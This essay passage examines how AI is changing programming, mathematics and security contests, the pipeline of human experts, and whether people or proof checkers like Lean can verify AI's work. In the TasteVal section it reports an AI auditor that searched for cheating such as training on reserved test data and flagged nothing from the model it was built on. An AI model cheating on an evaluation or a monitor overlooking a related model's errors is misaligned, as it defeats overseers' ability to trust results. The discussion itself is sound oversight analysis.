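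Advent of Code, a set of programming puzzles released every December, relies on persuasion instead. Its creator, Eric Wastl, tells people not to use AI and compares it to sending a friend to the gym in your place, according to *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (2025). He also removed the global leaderboard in 2025, and Advent of Code (2026) has none either. Without a ranking, people have less reason to cheat and can still practise if they want to, but those who practised mainly to reach the leaderboard have lost that incentive.

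Some changes in these contests are not responses to AI. Advent of Code now has fewer puzzles per year because of the free time Wastl needed to write them, according to its website.

### Limiting entries and asking for explanations

Some organisers accept that contestants will use AI and try to find out what they understand themselves. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, resembles a contest because researchers compete for a place in its programme. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

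The video requirement gives researchers a reason to understand a paper even if AI wrote most of it. But an author could rehearse an explanation prepared by AI, and viewers cannot ask follow-up questions. The requirement probably discourages careless submissions better than it measures expertise.

### Allowing every tool

ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow website faster. The organisers placed no restrictions on AI in 2026, partly because a complete ban was impossible to enforce, and partly because they thought the fastest entry should win however the team made it. But many people had reported that coding agents could quickly beat the winning scores on old ISUCON problems. The organisers worried that the contest would be decided by who spent the most on agents, according to *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), an account by a member of the team that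 set the problem.

They therefore built a problem that an agent couldn't solve by reading the code alone. The website was a photo-sharing service with users in Asia, Europe and America. All its servers initially shared one database in Asia, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Teams could fix many small faults and still score badly if they didn't see the need to move the data closer to the users. Other clues were in the server logs and in a history of posts too large to fit in memory.

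Agents made the programming much faster, but they could spend hours improving the wrong thing if nobody gave them the right information. The problem was meant to reward people who could work out what was slowing the site down and choose what to fix first. This is promising for training, since people will need that judgement in jobs where agents write most of the code.

The new problem may be harder for beginners to start on. Earlier contests almost always included an "N+1" fault, where a program fetches a hundred items from the database one at a time instead of all at once. Many people considered it the first thing to look for in ISUCON. The organisers left it out in 2026, partly because agents now fix it instantly. Beginners who could have found that fault themselves now have to start with a harder decision about how to divide data between continents.

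It is also unclear how long this kind of problem will stay difficult for AI. AtCoder made a similar assumption about its hardest contests in 2024 and had to abandon it within a year.

### Shortlists

An organiser with too many entries can also choose a few finalists and turn everyone else away. *When Everyone Can Submit*, which documents the growing competition on Kaggle and Freelancer, models the effect of such a shortlist. The organiser ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the best m, and publishes the ability of the strongest person left out. Each finalist then chooses a level of performance. A performance of e costs a person of ability x

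e / x

so the same work costs an abler person less. The finalist with the best performance wins.

Suppose the prize is 100 and so many people register that the finalists are almost equally able, with x close to 1. Each finalist knows her own ability but not her rivals' exact abilities. In equilibrium, she works until the cost of her effort is about equal to the prize multiplied by her chance of winning. With two finalists, the stronger has on average a two-thirds chance of winning, because the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two thirds. Applying the paper's formula to this case gives the following averages.

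| Number of finalists | Best finalist's performance | All other contestants' performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 33 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 53 | 47 |
| No shortlist, very large field | 50 | 50 |

A shortlist of two therefore raises the best performance by a third, which is the paper's main result. An organiser who wants one excellent program should admit only two people. Total performance is 100 in every row, so the size of the shortlist doesn't matter to an organiser who cares about the total.

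Who does the work matters for the supply of experts. In this model, if 1,000 people register and two become finalists, the other 998 do nothing. In real contests, people have to work to get through the qualifying rounds and may train for months beforehand. The model leaves this out by assuming the organiser already knows how able everyone is.

Organisers would have to judge ability from ratings, past results or CVs, and a newcomer has few of these. A talented seventeen-year-old could lose her place to an older programmer with a long record, and then have no chance to build one herself. If AI systems can also enter, they may have the best records, and a shortlist of two might include no people.

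The paper also recommends giving the whole prize to the winner. Szymanski and Valletti found a case for a second prize. The paper reaches a different conclusion because nobody in its shortlist model knows in advance who is strongest, and each finalist can still hope to come first.

### Counting people instead of entries

A rise in entries can hide a fall in the number of people practising. Suppose 100 hobbyists each write one Atari game a year by hand. If 40 of them switch to AI and each release a game every month, the yearly total rises from 100 to 540, but only 60 people still write games by hand.

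STOC's figures have this problem. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, up from about 800 before, despite the limit of five per author. The count doesn't show how many researchers were involved or how much of the work they did themselves. The growth on Kaggle is similarly hard to interpret. The paper on shortlists measures it in the Playground Series, a set of contests meant mainly for practice, so it could mean that more people are learning data science. It could equally mean that coding agents have made entering almost effortless.

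Counts of people are better, though few cover more than one year. ICPC reports that 60,948 students competed on 35,480 teams in the season leading to the 2026 World Finals. Teams of three would have 106,440 places, so the average student seems to have filled about 1.7, presumably because many competed at more than one stage. The number of teams could therefore rise if the same students entered more rounds.

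The number of students in the ICPC could be a useful measure over the next few years. The contest relies on a steady supply of new entrants, because students graduate and nobody can compete in more than two World Finals. If teenagers are giving up competitive programming now, university entries should begin to fall as that age group reaches university. Entries could also fall for other reasons, such as smaller computing departments.

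In 2026, 856 teams with 1,596 members registered for ISUCON, and 662 teams completed at least one test run during the contest. Nearly half of the registered teams (410) had only one member. AI may have made it easier to compete alone, so some beginners may have lost teammates who would have taught them. But people have always had reasons to enter alone, and checking whether the share of one-person teams has grown would require the same breakdown from the previous contest, in December 2024.

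Fewer entries wouldn't prove that fewer people were practising either. Like the chess players who bought computers, some programmers may enter fewer contests because they can now learn more at home.

AtCoder is well placed to study this because it plans to adjust how often it holds short and long heuristic contests based on participation. It could also count first-time contestants separately and check how many return after a year, which would show whether it is losing newcomers while regulars keep the total steady. Recording ages would help too, since a student and a 40-year-old engineer entering their first contest are at very different stages of developing expertise.

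### Do hacking contests still train people?

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, people break into deliberately vulnerable programs and websites to find hidden pieces of text called flags. Security specialists disagree about whether CTFs are still good training now that AI can find many of the flags. In October 2026, *Three Flags and a Funeral*, a podcast by the security company TrustedSec, discussed whether AI would end the contests or lead to their next stage.

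LakeCTF, a security contest based at the Swiss university EPFL, has banned all language models, including code completion. Its explanation, *The no-LLM policy*, argues that the best way to win is now to improve a team's AI agents instead of studying a type of security problem. It adds that "Beginners are not motivated to learn when their peers are using ChatGPT", and that people who write challenges are losing motivation too.

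The organisers have no plans to enforce the ban. Contestants use their own computers, so the organisers couldn't stop someone from running a model. They point out that contests have always had to trust people not to share flags or get outside help. But a contestant can cheat with AI alone, without finding someone on another team who is willing to help. Trust may be enough for people who come to have fun but less reliable for those who want a prize or a job.

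LakeCTF's organisers make the discouragement argument more directly than any of the others, in their remark about beginners. The remark is their impression, and they give no figures on how many beginners have left. They say every team of finalists wanted something done about AI, but finalists are the people least likely to be beginners.

Haris Pylarinos, the chief executive of Hack The Box, takes the opposite view. He told Pogorelec that "human judgment, validation and hands-on technical skill become more important, not less" as AI agents improve. His evidence is that the strongest teams use agents most. In the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent, compared with 16 of the next 75.

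That pattern fits his view, but it would also appear if agents had lifted ordinary teams into the top 25. Hack The Box acknowledges that a high rank is not evidence that agents put a team there. Registered agents earned only 4.6% of the points, which suggests that people still did most of the work. But that figure would not include any help that contestants got by pasting a challenge into a chatbot.

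The company's earlier comparison gives some support to LakeCTF. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. For example, if an average team solves 5 challenges without AI and a top team solves 20, these ratios imply that with AI they would solve 16 and about 34. The top team would then solve about twice as many as the average team, down from four times as many.

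If the teams with and without AI were otherwise similar, the tool helped weaker teams most, so years of training still gave a team an advantage, but a smaller one than before. However, the human-only group may have included more casual contestants who solved almost nothing, which would exaggerate the change.

In the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, half of all correct solutions arrived within 26 hours in 2024 and within 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from 2 to 15. These results can't settle the argument, because the challenges, the contestants and their tools all changed in those two years. Even a fair comparison of speed would not show what people learned by finding the flags.

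The two sides may be describing people with different levels of experience. An experienced tester who hands routine searching to an agent has more time for difficult problems, and already knows enough to notice when the agent makes a mistake. A beginner who does the same may get the flag without learning how the attack works. An organiser could test this by letting half of its new members use AI for a season, then asking all of them to break into the same unfamiliar system without AI.

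### What mathematicians and computing students are doing

Surveys and enrolment figures cover many more people than reports from individual contests do. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

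Almost all of the researchers answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so a survey taken a month later might have found even more pessimism. But people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Those who reported a lower chance of staying had also not necessarily decided to leave, and some may have been thinking of a job shortage that would force them out.

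We can learn little about contests from the survey, because its respondents were no longer training for olympiads. They were reacting to AI that could do mathematical research, the work they hoped to be paid for. In the student's sum from the beginning, this is a fall in W, the later value of being good at mathematics, and it would have happened even if no AI had entered a contest. Bradford's friends at school seem much less worried, perhaps because they are further from looking for a job.

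Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in the field fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the decline.

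These figures are stronger evidence of people changing their plans than the survey is, since the students have actually chosen something else. They also include newcomers, whom most of the contest studies leave out. But most computing students never enter a serious programming contest, and press reports link the decline to the loss of entry-level jobs. Graduate numbers may also have fallen because fewer foreign students came.

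The timing is another reason to doubt that contests caused the decline. Judging by the two-year figures, undergraduate numbers had already fallen by about 7% in autumn 2025. AI did not win an AtCoder final or outscore every contestant at the informatics olympiad until the summer of 2026, when most students starting that autumn had already chosen their courses.

A 12% fall in computing students does not necessarily mean a 12% fall in future experts. Computing had been growing fast, partly because it led to well-paid jobs, and some of those now choosing other subjects may never have liked programming much. If they account for the fall, the number of excellent programmers might not fall much. But talented students who need a secure income also have good reason to choose something else, and enrolment totals don't distinguish between the two groups.

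## Who checks AI's work, and how much skill it takes

When teenagers give up on contests, the future supply of people able to check AI's work shrinks only if contests help turn such teenagers into experts and checking takes an expert. Economists have followed olympiad contestants into their later careers, which gives some evidence on the first condition. The evidence on the second is newer and comes mostly from medicine, law and software rather than from contests.

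### Do contests create experts or find them?

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) compared IMO contestants' teenage results with the research they produced as adults, and found that exceptional talent at school carried over into adult work. In another version of the paper, they credit these teenagers with "an irreplaceable ability to create new ideas over their lifetime". One of their examples is Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect score at the 1982 olympiad and later proved the Poincaré conjecture.

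This shows that olympiads are good at finding future mathematicians, but not that they create any.

Agarwal and Gaule's other main finding is that contestants from low- and middle-income countries were less likely to become researchers than equally talented contestants from richer countries. Mathematics lost some of them even though the olympiad had identified their talent. Universities, money and visas probably explain more of that loss than anything in the contest.

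Contests are still useful for finding talented people. A gifted student whose school has no strong mathematics teacher may have no other way to get noticed. *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, calls teenage science competitions a powerful signal of later talent, although only about 1,000 students a year win medals at the international science olympiads. If AI made the rankings meaningless, universities would have to find these students some other way, and the students with the fewest connections would probably lose most.

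A randomised trial gives better evidence that olympiad training creates skill. Gaule and colleagues offered an advanced course to randomly chosen students, about half of whom barely took part. Comparing keen students with the others would have mixed the effect of the course with that of the keen students' own drive, so the researchers compared students who were offered the course with those who weren't. Dividing the difference in average scores by the average share of the course completed gives the effect of taking the full course. The trial's estimate for fully engaged students was 0.66 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about three quarters of her peers.

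In the trial, the course taught a lot to students who kept working at it, but access alone didn't make students do so. If some students keep working because they hope to win, an unbeatable AI could discourage them from learning the material even though the course was still available.

However, the trial measured olympiad mathematics, and it is unclear how much of that skill people use later. The mathematician Goro Shimura wrote that young people seriously interested in mathematics "will lose nothing by ignoring" the olympiad, according to the forum post *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*.

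### Finding people who can work without AI

Supervised contests may become better at identifying skilled people as other records of skill get worse. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can use AI while practising there, but the IOI and the ICPC ban it in their qualifying rounds and finals. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries to fix bugs.

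Among people who never reached either contest, those with stronger traces improved more slowly. Traces one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who did reach the contests, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Among those who had joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards these traces was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055).

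Yao suggests that some programmers let AI replace their practice while others use it to explain and check, and that the qualifying rounds keep out the first group. That is plausible, but programmers who improve without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt and need fewer retries, so the higher ICPC scores could partly reflect skill unrelated to AI. The shift in practice habits also didn't coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

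If Yao is right, an employer looking for people who can check AI's code should pay more attention to supervised contests and less to online ratings. Supervised contests would then help supply checkers by making them easier for employers to find, even if the contests taught them nothing.

### Former contestants as graders

Some former contestants already check AI's work. Former IMO medallists graded the proofs that earned an OpenAI model 35 points out of 42 on the 2025 problems, a result OpenAI describes as gold-medal level. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests, has also used human graders for written proofs. A grader who reads the proof can catch an invalid argument that reaches the right number, which software that compares only final answers would give full marks.

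For a later set of research problems called First Proof, OpenAI had its model work back and forth with ChatGPT on verification. For some problems, people then chose the best of a few attempts. It is common for AI to do much of the checking and for people to make the final choice.

The medallists behind Zheng and colleagues' LiveCodeBench Pro went line by line through 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings to find out why the programs were wrong. Hidden tests run by the contest software had already shown that they were. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the examples printed in the problem 45 more times, partly because it couldn't run its programs before submitting them.

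Developers could learn from that diagnosis what to work on, which they couldn't learn from a list of failed tests. But the models improved quickly. The best model in the study solved none of the hardest problems in early 2025, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's system was beating every human finalist at AtCoder. The study is good evidence that medallists can explain the mistakes of a model weaker than they are, but it can't show whether they could do the same for a stronger one.

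Experts also make the automatic tests. Zheng and colleagues took their problems from contests where a coordinator and at least two expert testers look for weaknesses in the test data until no known faulty program passes. Many of these testers presumably learned the work by competing. If fewer people compete, the tests may get worse before anyone notices a shortage of graders.

Medallists also build AI systems. The newsletter post *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* ranks OpenAI among the top four companies recruiting IMO gold medallists. According to the post, Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad project, has a gold medal from the informatics olympiad. Hiring medallists to train models may take them away from checking those models.

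*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a comparison of AI systems with human researchers, valued its 24 experts' time at $119 an hour. These experts designed experiments rather than grading AI, and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so that rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary grader earns or whether graders are scarce.

### How well experts and novices catch AI's mistakes

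If checking takes expertise, experts should catch more of AI's mistakes than novices do. In one of the more direct tests, which Yao reviews, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that doctors misdiagnosed more cases when an AI gave them bad advice than when they had no advice. This happened to experienced radiologists as well as to novices. Often the doctors had not monitored their own reasoning, or the AI's, closely enough.

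Experience therefore didn't protect the radiologists from bad advice, although they presumably knew enough to reject it. A checker needs the habit of doubting the AI as well as the knowledge to find its mistakes, and a medical career may not teach that habit.

Other studies in Yao's review suggest when people check AI's work closely. Abdel-Karim and colleagues (2023) found that physicians thought more critically about an AI's output when it conflicted with their own assessment and less critically when it agreed. Someone who knows too little to form an opinion can't notice a conflict, which is one reason to expect novices to be worse checkers. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave recruiters a high-quality AI tool, and they disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. If that result holds elsewhere, people will check AI least carefully when its mistakes have become rare and hard to find.

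People with demanding jobs can also miss AI's errors. On a task that GPT-4 couldn't do well, management consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. In experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after the AI had erred.

These results count against the simplest version of the checking link, in which people with expertise catch the errors. They don't show that expertise is unnecessary, because both groups in the radiology research had medical training. The comparison leaves out people who would have had no chance of spotting the mistake. A fuller test would give the same AI output, with known errors, to students, ordinary professionals and specialists, and pay them for each error they found. It could also tell half of them to reach their own answer before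 seeing the AI's.

### Does working with AI teach people to check it?

Beginners who use AI all day might learn to check it through experience, which would make up for some lost contests. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this idea. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year. They learned Trio, an unfamiliar library for handling several tasks at once. One group had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other had only documentation and web search. Everyone wrote two programs as quickly as possible and then took a quiz.

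The Decoder reports that the AI group averaged around 50% on the quiz and the others around 65%. Using AI harmed the engineers' ability to understand concepts, read code and debug, the skills that someone checking a program needs. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, so the AI group learned less and saved almost no time.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). The first group did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the engineers who asked questions may already have been more curious.

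Anthropic, where the researchers worked, links the result to oversight because people will need to catch errors in code that AI writes. The trial supports this link only indirectly, since it tested engineers on a library they had just started using and didn't ask them to find mistakes in AI-written code. An engineer who works with AI for a year might learn to recognise its typical errors, but a single session can't show this.

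Longer studies give mixed results. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI then outperformed colleagues who had never had the tool. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of their work was either poor or good, so AI may have helped some of them learn and kept others from learning. In a study of high-school mathematics, a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided the loss.

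How much people learn with AI therefore depends on the tool's design. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people learned more from a system built for teaching than from a plain assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations. The 95% range runs from 0.10 to 1.05, so the benefit could be small or very large. Both groups had AI, so the comparison can't show whether people learn more with the teaching system than without AI.

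Existing experts can also lose skill. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, endoscopists' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. If AI caused the fall, it reduced these doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth, without any shortage of recruits.

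### Proofs that a computer can check

All of this would matter much less if computers could do the checking, and in mathematics they increasingly can. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, which covered 372 mathematics problems, on 6 October 2026. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one by hand, the whole set would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about a year's work for 16 people. At $119 an hour, that would cost about $3.4 million, which an AI company could easily afford. Finding the right people would be harder, because a specialist in one branch of geometry may be unable to follow a paper in another.

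Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier results by fixed logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, the code fails to compile and Lean reports where. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that proofs can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. It also gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

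With a Lean proof, mathematicians can build on a theorem by a stranger or an AI without having to trust its author. No researcher can check every result her work relies on, so mathematicians have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they respect. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

Machines can now write such proofs on a very large scale. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof himself. The theorem was the last one remaining on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise.

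About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. The company withdrew three papers the day after posting them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two used that construction. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three had Lean code.

That pattern is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and if it had occurred in a randomly chosen paper, that paper would have had a 55% chance of having no code. The better reason to trust the papers with code is that a formal proof with a sign error won't compile.

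Lean itself can have bugs. In August 2026, its developers published an analysis of one in the part of the program that checks proofs. Such bugs are probably rare, and fixing one protects every later proof from it, whereas each new human referee can make the same mistakes as earlier ones.

### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement is the theorem people care about. Xena gives a short example, which in ordinary notation reads:

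for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject any attempt to prove it.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone adds a condition that no number can satisfy, such as n being both above 3 and below 2, the statement becomes automatically true because it applies to no numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

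Some of OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its papers, and the company never said that it all did. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could conclude that a computer had checked the whole result.

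Comparing the statements is usually easy for someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but it is much harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

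Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean therefore reduces the number of people who have to follow long proofs and makes people who understand definitions more important. Olympiads mainly train students to prove statements that somebody else has written clearly, which is the part of the work that AI and Lean are taking over. Knowing whether 5,600 lines describe the right groups takes graduate study, so mathematics could probably lose many olympiad contestants before it ran short of people to check formal statements, as long as enough students still reached graduate school.

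People also have to decide which theorems are worth having. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would at best waste resources and more probably do lasting damage. A poor definition in a shared library can affect every result that later uses it, and proof checkers don't detect whether a definition is awkward or irrelevant.

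### Fields without a checker

Programmers can check AI's work by running tests, and forecasters can check it by waiting for the event. Both methods leave some of the judgement to people, because a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing for its users, and a forecast about 2040 can't be scored for years.

In laboratory biology, checking AI's work means running the experiment, which can be slow and expensive. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which came from what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Biologists verified every task, so running the test required the same expertise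 it was testing for.

The laboratory's decision may not have been the best one. An agent with a better idea would lose marks for it, and only another biologist could notice the mistake in the grading.

Design has even less to check against. *DesignTaste* (2026) describes a standard method of judging creative work by collecting independent opinions from people who know the field. AI judges are cheaper, but researchers have found that the order and length of the answers can sway them, and that they can favor their own output. An illustrator who has stopped drawing may still judge pictures well, but someone who never learned to draw may find it harder to become a good judge.

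Contests are often held in fields where a computer can check the work, because automatic scoring makes them easy to run. It also makes it easy for developers to train AI on the same tasks. AI may therefore discourage contestants most in the fields that need human checkers least. Laboratory biology, where human judgement is hardest to replace, has no contest as important to it as the IOI is to young programmers, so its supply of experts depends much more on universities and junior jobs. Design is an exception because it has many contests but no objective score.

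### Checking an AI that has better judgement

Experts might stop being useful even in fields without a checker if AI's judgement became better than theirs. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures the last two on eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts worked on each task under the same rules, and the best human attempt set the standard.

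Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It would therefore need about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert did in 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, reliable scores, which real research seldom has. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not attempted the harder version.

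The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. If a program's score can vary by 0.5 between identical runs, a rise from 71.2 to 71.5 after a change to the program may be luck. The best human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any gain smaller than it. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. An expert who asked whether the model had repeated its experiments could catch a mistake by a system that does better research overall, though developers could probably train a model to ask the same question.

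Jaffe and Sherburn divided the checking between AI and people. An AI auditor based on Opus 5.5 searched each attempt for cheating, such as training on data that the rules reserved for testing, and people confirmed every case it flagged. This saved a great deal of reading, but people looked only at what the auditor flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final entries from Opus 5.5, the same model it was based on. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the errors of the AI it checks, and their warning applies directly here.

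TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of problems, where people seem to keep more of an advantage. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and the AI proposals fell well short. That comparison somewhat favours people, because proposals score higher when they agree with human researchers, and a brilliant idea that nobody else had would not match anything.

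*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most relevant of these tests for oversight, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experts agreed with the reference answers an estimated 77% of the time and the best model 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Experienced researchers set the reference answers after discussing their disagreements, and only the judgements they felt strongly about counted, so the experts' 77% applies to relatively clear cases.

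An expert who is right 77% of the time could still help check a more accurate AI. The table covers the case where both choose between two options and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI is right | Expert disagrees with it | AI is wrong when she disagrees | AI is wrong when she agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 69% | 17% |
| 90% | 28% | 27% | 3% |
| 99% | 24% | 3% | 0.3% |

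If the AI is right 60% of the time, she should overrule it whenever they disagree. If it is right 90% of the time, overruling it would usually be a mistake, but the AI is still about eight times as likely to be wrong when she disagrees as when she agrees. A laboratory could find 77% of the AI's errors by rechecking the 28% of cases where they disagree, though the recheck has to include something better than her opinion, such as a repeated experiment. If the AI is right 99% of the time, about 30 of every 31 disagreements would be false alarms, much like a Go professional's objections to KataGo, and few organisations would pay for the extra work unless a single error could do great harm.

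The checker's value in the table depends on her making different mistakes from the AI. If she accepted half of its answers without thinking, she would catch only about 38% of its errors. People who work with AI may also come to think like it. Fügener and colleagues (2021), whose work Yao also reviews, found that AI advice made each person more accurate but people's answers more alike, so groups working with AI lost much of their members' knowledge that the AI lacked. A checker who learned her field without relying on AI might then catch errors that a more accurate colleague trained on the AI's answers would miss.
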